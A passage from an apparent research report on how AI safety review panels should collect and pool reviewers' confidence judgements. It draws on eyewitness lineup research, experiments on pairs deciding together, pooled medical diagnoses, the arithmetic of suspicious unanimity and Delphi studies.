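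If these four practices were unrelated, all four would occur together about 14% of the time (0.84 × 0.69 × 0.76 × 0.31). Departments that adopt one reform probably adopt others, so the true figure may have been higher, but it could not have been much above 31%. That figure would still include lineups in which the suspect stood out, because the four percentages don't account for this. Several states have since required lineups to be run by officers who don't know who the suspect is. Loftus and Greenspan also ask how courts should treat a lineup that meets only two or three of the conditions, and how to stop investigators from exaggerating how sound their procedures were.

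Citing Garrett's research, Wixted and Wells wrote that most of the people whom DNA evidence cleared after a mistaken identification were first identified with low confidence. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) challenges this claim. Garrett had obtained trial records for 161 such cases. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. Adding the cases in which a witness had initially picked somebody else or nobody, or had not seen the attacker's face, brings the total to 91, or 57%. The trial records for the other 70 cases contain no such sign of doubt, and police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161.

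The 91 cases suggest that early warning signs were common. They don't show that highly confident first mistakes were rare, which some of Wixted's later work with other colleagues claimed. The 70 missing cases are hard to interpret because, according to the research on feedback, a witness who had been unsure might honestly testify to having been certain. Some of these witnesses may have been like Thompson, while others may have been confident and wrong from the beginning.

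Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that a witness's memory can change before the first lineup. They imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer, then sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk decides he is the attacker and later picks him from a lineup with high confidence. The officers could meet all five conditions and still record confidence that came partly from the newspaper. In a registry of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, 46% of the defendants had first become suspects because of an eyewitness's memory, such as a description or a chance sighting in the street.

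People also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. Children under 11 tend to be overconfident when they identify the wrong person, and confidence is also a weaker guide to accuracy for adults of 40 and over.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, think Wixted and Wells put too much weight on the five conditions. They warn that jurors might ignore confidence whenever police failed to meet even one. They note that even with biased lineups, confident witnesses were more accurate than hesitant ones, although the highest accuracy was lower than with fair lineups. In another experiment, witnesses whom an officer steered towards an innocent suspect were less confident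 in their choice, so their confidence still suggested that the choice was wrong.

Mickes and colleagues also cite an experiment in which identifications of the suspect were 93% accurate whether or not witnesses were warned that the culprit might be absent. This is weaker support for their argument because the experimenters did not collect confidence ratings in those two conditions, so the result can't show how leaving out the warning affected the link between confidence and accuracy.

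### Confidence and speed

Some researchers have looked for a sign of accuracy that relies less on witnesses' self-reports. People who identify the right person tend to do so faster than those who make a mistake. In 2002, Dunning and Perretta claimed that a cutoff of 10 to 12 seconds best separated right from wrong identifications, and that identifications made within that time were nearly 90% accurate.

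*Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency* (2006) reports that the best time limit changed with the delay before the lineup and the number of people in it. An officer therefore can't apply the same limit to every case. The paper also reports that accuracy within the limit was much lower than Dunning and Perretta had claimed.

In *Confidence and response time as indicators of eyewitness identification accuracy*, Seale-Carlisle, Colloff and colleagues plotted the accuracy of suspect identifications against response time, much as Wixted and Wells had done with confidence. A separate article reports four preregistered experiments that compared the two measures directly. Correct identifications were faster than mistaken ones whether witnesses' memories were strong or weak, but speed was a significantly weaker guide to accuracy than confidence.

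Berkowitz and colleagues cite findings that a witness's confidence, speed and general ability to recognise faces together predict accuracy better than confidence alone. To use all three, police would have to time each identification and give each witness a separate test of face recognition.

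## How panels differ from single witnesses

Safety panels resemble eyewitness lineups in that other people can change what someone believes and how strongly they believe it. But the two settings also differ in the six ways listed in the table. The eyewitness findings suggest recording everyone's confidence at the start and then trusting whoever is most sure, but because of these differences, that rule may not work for a panel.

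| Feature | Witness at a sound lineup | Reviewer on an AI safety panel |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the judgement | Memory of a face | Inference from test results and experience |
| Question | Is the suspect the person I saw? | Often open, such as how an attacker could use the model |
| Answers known to be wrong | The fillers, usually at least five | Usually none |
| Comparison of confidence | One witness at different times, or witnesses to different crimes | Colleagues judging the same question |
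| Evidence | What the witness saw | Often one briefing and one set of results |
| Later proof | Always in staged crimes, sometimes in real ones | Possible for test results, rare for actual harm |

### Memory, open questions and fillers

A witness can't observe the crime again, so any later gain in confidence is suspect. A reviewer can reread the results, run another test or hear about a flaw that a colleague found, and may be right to become more confident. A panel therefore has less reason than a court to prefer initial confidence ratings to later ones, though it needs the initial ratings to see what changed.

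Reviewers can also show each other their evidence, which a witness can't do with a memory. However, AI systems change every few months, and according to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, experts tend to judge badly in changing, unpredictable fields.

Reviewers also answer a more open question than witnesses do. A witness viewing a six-person lineup can pick one person or nobody, so researchers can calculate how often a guess would land on the suspect. They can't calculate this for a reviewer who has to describe how a safeguard might fail. Votes are also difficult to count, because someone has to decide whether differently worded answers are the same. For example, one reviewer might write that users could split a dangerous request into parts, and another that the filter checks only one message at a time.

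An organiser could imitate fillers by giving reviewers six anonymous sets of test results, one from the new model and five from older models that months of public use have shown to be below the threshold. A reviewer who says an older model has crossed the threshold is wrong, and someone who picked a set at random would make that mistake five times in six. However, the new model will often have the best scores, which would make it stand out like the only person in a lineup with a black eye. For a fair comparison, the organiser would need older models with similar results.

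### Pairs who share their confidence

Eyewitness researchers usually compare people who witnessed different crimes or took part in different trials of an experiment. But when two reviewers on a panel disagree about the same question, the organiser needs to know whether the more confident one is more likely to be right.

In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues studied joint decisions with a simple visual task. Two people each saw two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each privately chose which display they thought had the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity by how sharply their answers changed as the contrast increased. In 15 pairs of similarly sensitive people, the pair did significantly better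 than its more sensitive member.

The results fitted a model in which partners tell each other only how confident they are. Each person's impression consists of the true contrast plus some noise, and a more sensitive person has less noise. Confidence reflects the strength of the impression relative to that person's own noise. Adding two such signals adds the sensitivities, *s*₁ + *s*₂, but it also doubles the variance of the noise, so:

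sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

This gives the less sensitive person too much weight. If partners could also communicate how noisy their impressions were, their joint sensitivity could reach at most √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better member's. The table compares the two formulas, setting the better member's sensitivity at 1.

| Less sensitive member | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing impressions and noise |
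|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Pairs who share their confidence should therefore do worse than their better member when one person is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other. Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding noise to some people's displays. When only one partner had added noise, pairs did no better on average than their better member, and most pairs below the 41% cut-off did worse. The noise changed from trial to trial without warning, so partners had little chance to learn whom to trust. Reviewers who know that one of them is new to the subject might do better.

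Two further experiments tested conversation and feedback separately. Pairs who saw each other's choices and learned the right answer after every trial, but could not talk, did no better than their more sensitive member. Pairs who talked but never learned the right answers still did better than their more sensitive member. This is encouraging for AI safety, where reviewers seldom find out who was right, but the task gave people little reason to make the same mistakes with confidence.

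### When most people are wrong

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, produced a similar gain without any conversation. He had 38 people do the same visual task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He then grouped their results into 19 pairs and used the more confident member's answer on each trial. In 18 of the 19 pairs, the answers chosen this way were more accurate than the better member's own.

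The rule backfired in other tasks, where Koriat had deliberately included misleading items. People judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and Koriat separated the items that most people got right from those that most got wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Better member | Worse member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
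|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

The "better member" is the one who scored higher on the whole task, so they sometimes scored lower than the other member on part of it. On the misleading items, the more confident answer was right less often than either member's own answers.

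Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling clues from memory or from what they see, and feel confident when the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues. Suppose 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney and the rest to Canberra, the right answer, and each person thinks of five at random. About 84% of people will think of more clues for Sydney than for Canberra. Nearly 99% of those whose five clues all agree will say Sydney, compared with 70% of those whose clues split three to two, so the most confident people are wrong most often. If 70% of the clues pointed to the right answer instead, the most confident people would be right nearly 99% of the time.

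On this account, confidence indicates how popular an answer is likely to be, and popular answers are usually right. Across the line and shape questions, following the more confident person scored 3.4 points higher than the better member on ordinary questions and 6.7 points lower on misleading ones. At those rates, the rule helps overall if fewer than about a third of the questions are misleading. It may still harm a safety panel's accuracy if the misleading questions are the ones about new and dangerous abilities.

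In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) tested whether real conversation would correct these mistakes. Forty pairs of students judged lines, first alone and then together. Talking made them more accurate on the ordinary items and less accurate on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed (57.7% alone, 57.2% together). When pairs reached a wrong answer on a misleading item, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. Another forty pairs showed the same pattern with geography questions, such as whether Lima is west of Miami. When partners disagreed, the joint answer matched the more confident person's in 58% of cases for lines and 65% for geography, excluding ties.

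An argument can persuade a group despite more confident opposition when someone can prove the answer. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche, Sander and Mercier in which groups working on reasoning problems tended to adopt the right answer even if its supporter was less confident than the others. Some safety questions allow this kind of proof, but often in only one direction. A reviewer who has found a way past a safeguard can demonstrate it to the panel, but a reviewer who thinks there is no way past it cannot prove that.

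The British Psychological Society reported that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig raised a practical difficulty with Koriat's results. An organiser can't know when to follow the less confident reviewer without some way to recognise in advance which questions mislead most people.

### Comparing one person's confidence with another's

Koriat adjusted the ratings before comparing them, because some people are habitually more confident than others. In effect, he measured how far each rating was above or below that person's norm. Suppose one reviewer, Farah, gives ratings that average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, while another, Greg, averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10. On one question, Farah says 90% and Greg says 80%. Farah is no more confident than usual, but Greg is two standard deviations above his average. Choosing the more confident answer would therefore mean choosing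 Farah's before the adjustment and Greg's after it.

The adjustment requires many ratings from each person, so a panel that judges a single model once can't use it. It also removes differences in confidence that reflect real differences in skill. Farah, for example, might be more confident because she knows more. In the odd-patch task, raw ratings gave the same pattern as adjusted ones, but that may not hold for experts from different fields. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that many studies have found that the same number or phrase expresses very different degrees of uncertainty in different people.

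Talking may help people develop a common scale for expressing confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes earlier work by Fusaroli and colleagues, in which partners came to express confidence in more similar ways and pairs whose language converged more also gained more accuracy. It also describes "confidence matching", in which partners bring their levels of confidence into line. If an expert and a novice did this, their later ratings would make them look equally reliable, and an organiser would need their first ratings to see any difference.

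*Does interaction matter?* tested whether picking the more confident answer could replace conversation in a visual task. This method worked as well as conversation for partners of nearly equal reliability, but less well when their reliability differed. People who talked could take into account how credible their partner's confidence was.

Koriat also tried the rule on one person's answers to the same question a week apart. On ordinary items, the more confident answer was right 82.5% of the time, compared with an average of 81.2% for the two sessions. The gap between the more and less confident answers was 2.7 points, compared with 6.6 when the answers came from two people. The correlation was 0.63 between one person's two answers and 0.02 between different people's answers. Asking the same reviewer twice adds less than asking a second reviewer, unless the second makes the same mistakes.

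### Reputation and self-rating

An organiser who can't compare confidence in individual answers might choose reviewers by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether reputation predicts performance in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, then predicted how well they and the others would do on questions from their field. They answered five to ten questions privately, discussed the answers, and answered again.

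People's ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85. This was true even in workshops where most participants had just met and each person had introduced themselves for about a minute. Colleagues generally gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience, but colleagues' ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

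These results don't rule out a link between reputation and accuracy. In a group of twenty, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and the correlation in one workshop of that size fell just short. People with higher ratings were slightly more accurate in four of the six workshops before discussion and in five after it. The average correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.17 before discussion and 0.21 after. At that strength, reputation would explain less than 5% of the variation in accuracy, too little to justify relying on the most senior person.

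In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's answers before discussion, or more accurate. This comparison favours the group because everyone's average accuracy had improved by the end, so some of the group's advantage came from the discussion and not from averaging.

Evidence from other groups is mixed. Hemming and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy among their Great Barrier Reef participants by age, title, employer or experience advising on the reef, although people who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports an experiment in which combining the answers of people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" gave worse predictions than combining everyone's. That group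 had only 32 people, about a tenth of the sample, so their errors also had less chance to cancel.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in a study of wound care, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*. Staff who trusted their own diagnoses were more accurate, as were those with a relevant formal qualification, who were right 85% of the time. Years of experience made no significant difference. Judging a wound is a narrower and more familiar task than predicting what a new AI model will allow people to do. An organiser would need test questions to find out which result applies to a particular panel.

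### Pooling medical diagnoses

Medicine is a closer comparison for safety panels than eyewitness research, because several doctors can look at the same image and infer what is wrong. Doctors can also often learn the right answer later. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) combined doctors' separate diagnoses of breast and skin cancer into simulated groups. Each group's answer was either the diagnosis of its most confident doctor or the one most of its doctors gave, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. Both rules gave similar results. Groups tended to beat their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy varied widely.

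If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If instead one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker doctors can outvote the best one. Smaller differences in accuracy do less harm. If the doctors are right 80%, 75% and 70% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

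*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for X-rays of the lower spine. Even groups of readers of unequal skill did better than their average member, so pooling still makes sense when nobody knows who the best reader is, as is often the case on a safety panel.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed options, such as whether an image shows cancer, as *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* points out. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) is an exception. Doctors and medical students listed possible diagnoses for online cases, and a formula combined their lists. Even groups of two did better than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists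 beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. Human experts had to decide whether each diagnosis matched the right one. An AI safety panel would also have to match answers, usually without a right answer to compare them with.

### Adopting a partner's details

All of these gains depend on people contributing something of their own. In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed how easily conversation can mix one person's account with another's. They showed the two people in each pair different films of the same crime, each with some details missing from the other. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person described it alone, while others did not. Of the witnesses who had talked, 71% reported details they had picked up in the discussion. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

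The details came from the partner's film, so they were part of the event. The witness's mistake was to remember seeing them. A detective who heard the same detail from both people would think two witnesses had seen it, when only one had.

Reviewers are supposed to learn from each other, and the hidden-profile experiments show what happens when they don't. But an organiser still needs to know how many people found something independently. Suppose one reviewer mentions in a meeting that a model gave dangerous laboratory advice, and four colleagues later include this in their reports. The panel then has five reports based on one observation, and if that observation was a mistake, all five are wrong. First-pass judgements help if reviewers also note where each piece of evidence came from, because people may not remember this accurately after a discussion.

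### Why unanimity can mislead

Reviewers can share a mistake without speaking to each other. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how such mistakes affect the value of agreement. It starts from ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty, because unanimity suggested that the court had missed something.

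Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness looks at a lineup. If the lineup is sound, each witness independently has an 80% chance of naming him if he is guilty and a 20% chance if he is innocent. But there is a 5% chance that the lineup is flawed, perhaps because he is the only person in it who fits the description, and then every witness names him whether or not he is guilty.

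If *n* witnesses all name him, the two possibilities predict this with the following probabilities:

- if guilty: *G* = 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.05
- if innocent: *I* = 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.05

Because the starting odds are even, the probability of guilt is *G*/(*G* + *I*). For three witnesses, *G* is 0.536 and *I* is 0.058, which gives 90%. The probability that the procedure failed also changes with each witness. It equals 0.05 divided by the average of *G* and *I*.

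| Witnesses, all naming the suspect | Guilt, if the procedure cannot fail | Guilt, with a 5% chance of failure | Chance that the procedure failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 10% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 75% | 50% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 55% | 90% |

The probability that the suspect is guilty peaks when three witnesses all name him, then falls as more do. Even if he is guilty and the lineup is sound, ten witnesses would all name him only 11% of the time, because each has a one-in-five chance of failing to. A faulty lineup produces that result every time. After ten witnesses have named him, the lineup is about equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, he is almost certainly guilty. If it is faulty, the identifications are not evidence either way, and the chance is still 50%. The average of the two is 75%.

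A single dissenter can therefore make the case stronger. If nine of ten witnesses name the suspect, the lineup can't have had a fault that makes everyone name him, and the odds of guilt are more than 65,000 to 1. Real faults are less absolute, so a dissenter still helps, but much less. If a faulty lineup made each witness name him 90% of the time, the probability of guilt would be 93% when nine of ten named him and 87% when all ten did.

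Gunn and colleagues used error rates from an eyewitness experiment, in which witnesses picked a guilty suspect about half the time, and assumed that 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect in a biased lineup. When the chance of bias was 1%, confidence in the suspect's guilt began to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reached 95%. When it was 1 in 10,000, confidence began to fall after five, and ten unanimous identifications were weaker evidence of guilt than three. They chose these chances of bias for illustration and suspected that the true ones were higher.

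### Reviewers who share a briefing

The same arithmetic applies to ten reviewers who all rely on one developer's briefing. Suppose each would call a safe model safe 80% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the briefing omits something important and leads all of them to call the model safe, whether or not it is. If all ten call it safe, the probability that it is safe is 75%, which is lower than if the organiser had asked only three reviewers and all three had called it safe. If the chance of a misleading briefing is 20%, the probability after ten unanimous "safe" judgements falls to 59%.

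Having the reviewers write their answers privately before they talk does not remove the briefing's influence, because they were briefed before they wrote anything. Their confidence does not show whether the briefing was right either, since a persuasive but wrong briefing may leave them all very sure.

The calculation assumes that misleading briefings are equally common for safe and dangerous models. But they may be more common for dangerous models, because their developers have more bad results to overlook or leave out. If four out of five misleading briefings concerned dangerous models, the probability that a model was safe would eventually fall towards 20% as more reviewers agreed that it was safe.

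Agreement is less suspicious when the question is easy. If reviewers with a sound briefing were right 99% of the time, ten of them would all call a safe model safe in 90% of cases, and a unanimous verdict of "safe" would imply about a 95% probability that the model is safe. An organiser who has reviewers' first-pass confidence can use it to judge how much agreement to expect. Ten reviewers who each found the question difficult and gave themselves a 70% or 80% chance of being right should rarely all agree.

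The variance formula in the case for averaging showed that reviewers who share errors add little to one another, but a second source of evidence can add a great deal. Suppose five of the ten reviewers use the developer's briefing, the other five use an outside evaluator's results, and each source has an independent 5% chance of misleading its group. If all ten call the model safe, the probability that it is safe is 98%, compared with 75% when they all use the same briefing. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 provided some evidence from a second source, but tests that an outside evaluator runs on a developer's systems, with the developer's instructions, may still share some of the briefing's faults.

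## Whether recording first improves group accuracy

Organisers who collect judgements before a meeting hope to make the panel's final answer more accurate. Testing this requires questions with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from general-knowledge quizzes, forecasts and attempts to repeat published experiments. Much of this evidence doesn't test whether collecting judgements first improves the group's final answer.

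### Three comparisons

To find out whether recording estimates before discussion improves accuracy, researchers need some groups that write nothing until they have talked. Suppose reviewers write down estimates that are off by 12 points on average, discuss them, and then write new ones that are off by 8. The discussion seems to have helped, but writing first may have contributed nothing, because a panel that went straight into discussion might also have ended up 8 points off.

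| What researchers compare | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| Groups that write answers and then talk, with groups that only talk | Whether recording first helps |
| People's private answers after talking, with their own earlier ones | Whether people learn from the discussion |
| A group's answer after talking, with the plain average of first answers | Whether a meeting adds anything to an average |

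Studies that compare people's answers before and after discussion need everyone to write first, so they can't show what writing first contributes. They can also make a meeting look more useful than it was. As the case for averaging showed, individuals can become more accurate while their average stays the same, in which case the organiser could have done just as well by averaging the first answers.

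These comparisons concern accuracy, not agreement. Panel members can move closer together while moving away from the truth, so measuring only how much they converged doesn't show whether their judgements improved.

### Writing first compared with only talking

The closest thing to a direct test is a 1973 experiment by Gustafson, Shukla and colleagues, which Seaver describes in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978). People judged how much more likely a given height was for a man than for a woman. Some answered alone, and the experimenters averaged their answers, while others used Delphi. Others talked in groups and then answered privately. The rest did the same but also answered privately before talking, a sequence called estimate-talk-estimate. According to Seaver, that early answer was the only difference between the two kinds of discussion group.

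The groups that estimated, talked and estimated again came closest to the true ratios, while the Delphi groups did worst. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, add that the Delphi groups' final answers were less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of the eight items. On six of the eight items, the final answers were also less accurate than the average answer of people who had worked alone.

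The size of the winning groups' advantage depends on the scale used to measure error. Gregory Fischer, who ran a similar study in 1975, pointed out that a large error in a ratio can be a small error in a probability. If a certain height is 20 times as likely for a man as for a woman, a group might estimate 50 times. When men and women are equally common, the correct probability that a person of that height is a man is 95.2%, and the group's estimate implies 98.0%. The ratio is off by 30, but the probability is off by less than three points. If the correct ratio is 1 and a group says 2, the ratio is off by only 1, but the probability is off by 17 points. A different scale could therefore have changed the gaps between procedures, and perhaps how the procedures ranked.

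Two similar experiments, Fischer's own study and one by Gough, also from 1975, don't test the effect of recording first, because even the groups that talked freely had written individual answers beforehand. Those groups then had to agree on one answer. Gough found a small advantage for estimate-talk-estimate and preferred it, but Seaver thought the advantage too small to justify that preference. Fischer found almost no difference between the procedures. These results suggest that it mattered little whether a group finished by agreeing on an answer or by answering privately again.

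Comparisons of Delphi with ordinary meetings offer weaker evidence. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counted five studies in which Delphi groups did better, one in which they did worse and two ties. But Delphi also keeps participants anonymous, replaces conversation with written feedback and doesn't require agreement, so the better results may not come from recording first. According to Seaver, one of the five favourable studies (Van de Ven and Delbecq, 1974) measured how many ideas each group produced and how satisfied its members were, not accuracy.

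Seaver also describes an early RAND experiment in which Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face discussion on 13 of 20 questions. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 13 by chance about a quarter of the time. Rowe and Wright also warn that the groups in Delphi studies are usually much simpler than real ones.

Deutsch and Gerard's line-judging experiment isolated the effect of writing judgements down first, but only when the majority was wrong. For groups that exchange real information, the evidence that recording first improves accuracy comes largely from one experiment on judging people's heights.

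### What the Delphi wins consist of

Far more studies have compared the accuracy of a panel's later answers with that of its earlier ones. The 1999 review's best-known figure is that Delphi groups outperformed "statistical groups", whose members never interact, in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Rowe and Wright later broke down this count.

| Delphi's final answers, compared with a plain average | Studies |
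|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate more often than not, or by an amount that could be chance | 5 |
| More accurate only in some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Only five of the twelve wins are clear, and two of those may be separate analyses of the same data. A tally also counts a tiny gain the same as a large one. Several studies that could have compared rounds did not report the difference, so it is unknown whether they would have added wins or losses.

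The count combines two kinds of comparison with a plain average. Some researchers compared a panel's last round with the average of its own first round, and others compared it with the average of a separate group who answered once. Using the panel's own first round keeps the people the same, which matters in small studies. However, panellists who expect others to see their answers may think harder from the start, which may make their first-round average more accurate than that of people who expect no audience. Comparing the last round with the first would then understate the benefit of the whole procedure, because the first answers already include some of it.

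In one of the studies where Delphi tied, by Sniezek in 1990, all the panellists had the same information. Rowe and Wright note that they therefore had nothing to learn from each other. Reviewers who have all read the same developer's briefing are in a similar position, unless they noticed different things in it or bring different experience to it.

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Jolson and Rossow (1971) gave general-knowledge questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel, who became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions from outside it. Riggs (1983) had students predict the winning margins of college football games, and Delphi helped more with the game they knew more about. Parenté and colleagues (1984) found that panels improved at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would. Whether a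 model has crossed a capability threshold is closer to the second kind of question, though one study is weak evidence.

### Why second answers improve

People who answer twice may improve just because they have thought again. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* describes work by Herzog and Hertwig (2009), who asked people for a second estimate after encouraging them to consider why their first might be wrong. Averaging a person's two estimates raised accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 7 points for averaging the estimates of two different people. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, averaging one person's two answers reduced error by 6%, or by 16% when the answers were given three weeks apart.

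Researchers can allow for this by having some people answer again without seeing anyone else's views. Two studies that did this found feedback useless or even harmful. But most Delphi experiments send panellists only a mean or median, so they can see that they differ from the group but not why.

In a 1996 study, Rowe and Wright had people answer questions, then answer again after receiving no feedback, the group's averages, or the other members' reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons improved most. They changed their answers less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. People in the other two conditions made bigger changes that were no more likely to be improvements, so the size of the revisions is not a reliable sign of a productive meeting.

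Seeing only other people's numerical estimates can improve accuracy. In an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people estimated the calories in 20 foods, then saw five other people's estimates for each and answered again. Their average error fell from 91.2 to 76.2 calories, or about 16%. This improvement is relative to their own first estimates, and a simple average of all six estimates might have been as accurate or more accurate.

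Adding rounds doesn't always improve accuracy. Brockhoff (1975) found that panels improved up to the third round and then got worse, while Erffmeyer and colleagues (1986) found improvement up to the fourth and none afterwards. Opinions generally converge over successive rounds, so an organiser who continues until everyone agrees may go past the most accurate round. Rowe and Wright advise stopping when answers stop changing, even if they still differ, because experts may have good reasons to disagree.

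It isn't clear whether panellists should exchange their reasons in writing or aloud. Of six studies that compared Delphi with estimate-talk-estimate groups, two favoured talking (including the experiment on heights), one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

### A meeting compared with an average

Seaver's experiment shows how the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. He tested ten groups of four people who knew each other, mostly graduate students in Los Angeles. They answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and gave a probability that each answer was right, with bonuses that rewarded honest probabilities. Everyone answered privately first. Depending on the set of questions, the group then used Delphi, gave reasons without open discussion, discussed freely before answering again, talked until it agreed, or did not interact at all.

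Seaver used a scoring rule that converts exactly into the Brier score, on which lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

| Answers scored | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individuals, before interacting | 0.253 |
| Individuals, after interacting | 0.230 |
| Plain average of the group, before | 0.219 |
| Plain average of the group, after | 0.212 |
| Answer the group agreed on, where it had to agree | 0.222 |

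On their own, people did slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time, because they were overconfident. Interacting with the others improved their answers noticeably, but a plain average of their first answers did better still. Interaction improved the average's score by only 0.007, which could be chance, and the answers that groups agreed on were no better than the average of first answers. Looking only at how much individuals improved would therefore overstate the value of holding a meeting, because averaging the first answers already captured most of the benefit.

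Requiring groups to agree brought their members' answers closer together but did not make them more accurate. The spread of individual answers shrank by 53% in groups that had to agree and by about a quarter in the others.

Seaver also found that a person who disagreed with the other three switched sides 48% of the time, while members of the majority switched 15% of the time. When all four already agreed, 58% of their answers became more confident after the interaction. As with Koriat's pairs, this could make a shared mistake look more certain.

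Interaction made individuals better calibrated but made their average judgement less well calibrated. Before people talk, their disagreements keep their average confidence lower. If one person gives an answer a 90% probability and another gives it 30%, the average is 60%. If discussion then persuades the second person, the average may rise to 85%, although the group may have learned little that justifies the increase.

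A second session showed the same effect on ranges. The groups answered questions about percentages by spreading probability over the possible values. Seaver scored a perfect answer as 1 and an answer that treated every value as equally likely as 0. Individuals' scores improved from −0.19 to −0.04 after they interacted, while the group average's score fell from 0.005 to −0.06, a small but statistically significant loss. The range containing the middle half of the group average's probability narrowed from about 27 percentage points to 16, so the groups became more precise but not more accurate.

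The participants were students answering quiz questions, so they had few specialised facts to share. Experts who have seen different test results should gain more from talking. Because everyone wrote down their answers before the discussion, the experiment also can't show how groups would have done without this step.

### When discussion beats the average

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) looked for conditions under which discussion improves a team's accuracy. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* reports that they studied 969 face-to-face discussions among 211 teams. Discussion made a team more accurate only when its more accurate members had been more confident than the others beforehand. The researchers call such teams collectively well calibrated, though in this report's terms that property is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

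This is probably because confident people have more influence. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many of 100 attacks will get past a safeguard, and the truth is 20. Their first answers are 20, 40 and 45, which average 35. If the reviewer who said 20 is the most confident and gets 60% of the influence, with the other two sharing the rest equally, the group ends up at 29. If that reviewer is the least confident and gets only 20%, the group ends up at 38, further from the truth than the average.

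An organiser could therefore use first-pass confidence without simply trusting whoever is most sure, by giving the panel test questions and checking whether its confident members are usually its accurate ones. If they are, a discussion is more likely to help. If confidence and accuracy are unrelated or negatively related, the average of first answers may be safer. The result would apply to the real questions only if the test questions resemble them, because Koriat's experiments showed that the same people's confidence can be a good guide to accuracy on ordinary questions and a bad one on misleading questions.

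Another way to limit one person's influence is to hold several small meetings. Navajas and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on group answers. The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people in total, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first answers.

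In this comparison, discussion was clearly more accurate than a plain average. People within a group could correct each other's mistakes and work out an answer from what they knew. Because the groups did not hear each other, a persuasive person could mislead only one of them, and the groups' remaining errors could partly cancel. An organiser with twenty reviewers could copy this by holding four separate meetings and comparing the results, which would also show whether the groups had reached the same view independently. However, the method may suit AI safety judgements less well than facts like the height of a tower, where one person in five may know something useful and be able to explain it.

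### Forecasts and published findings

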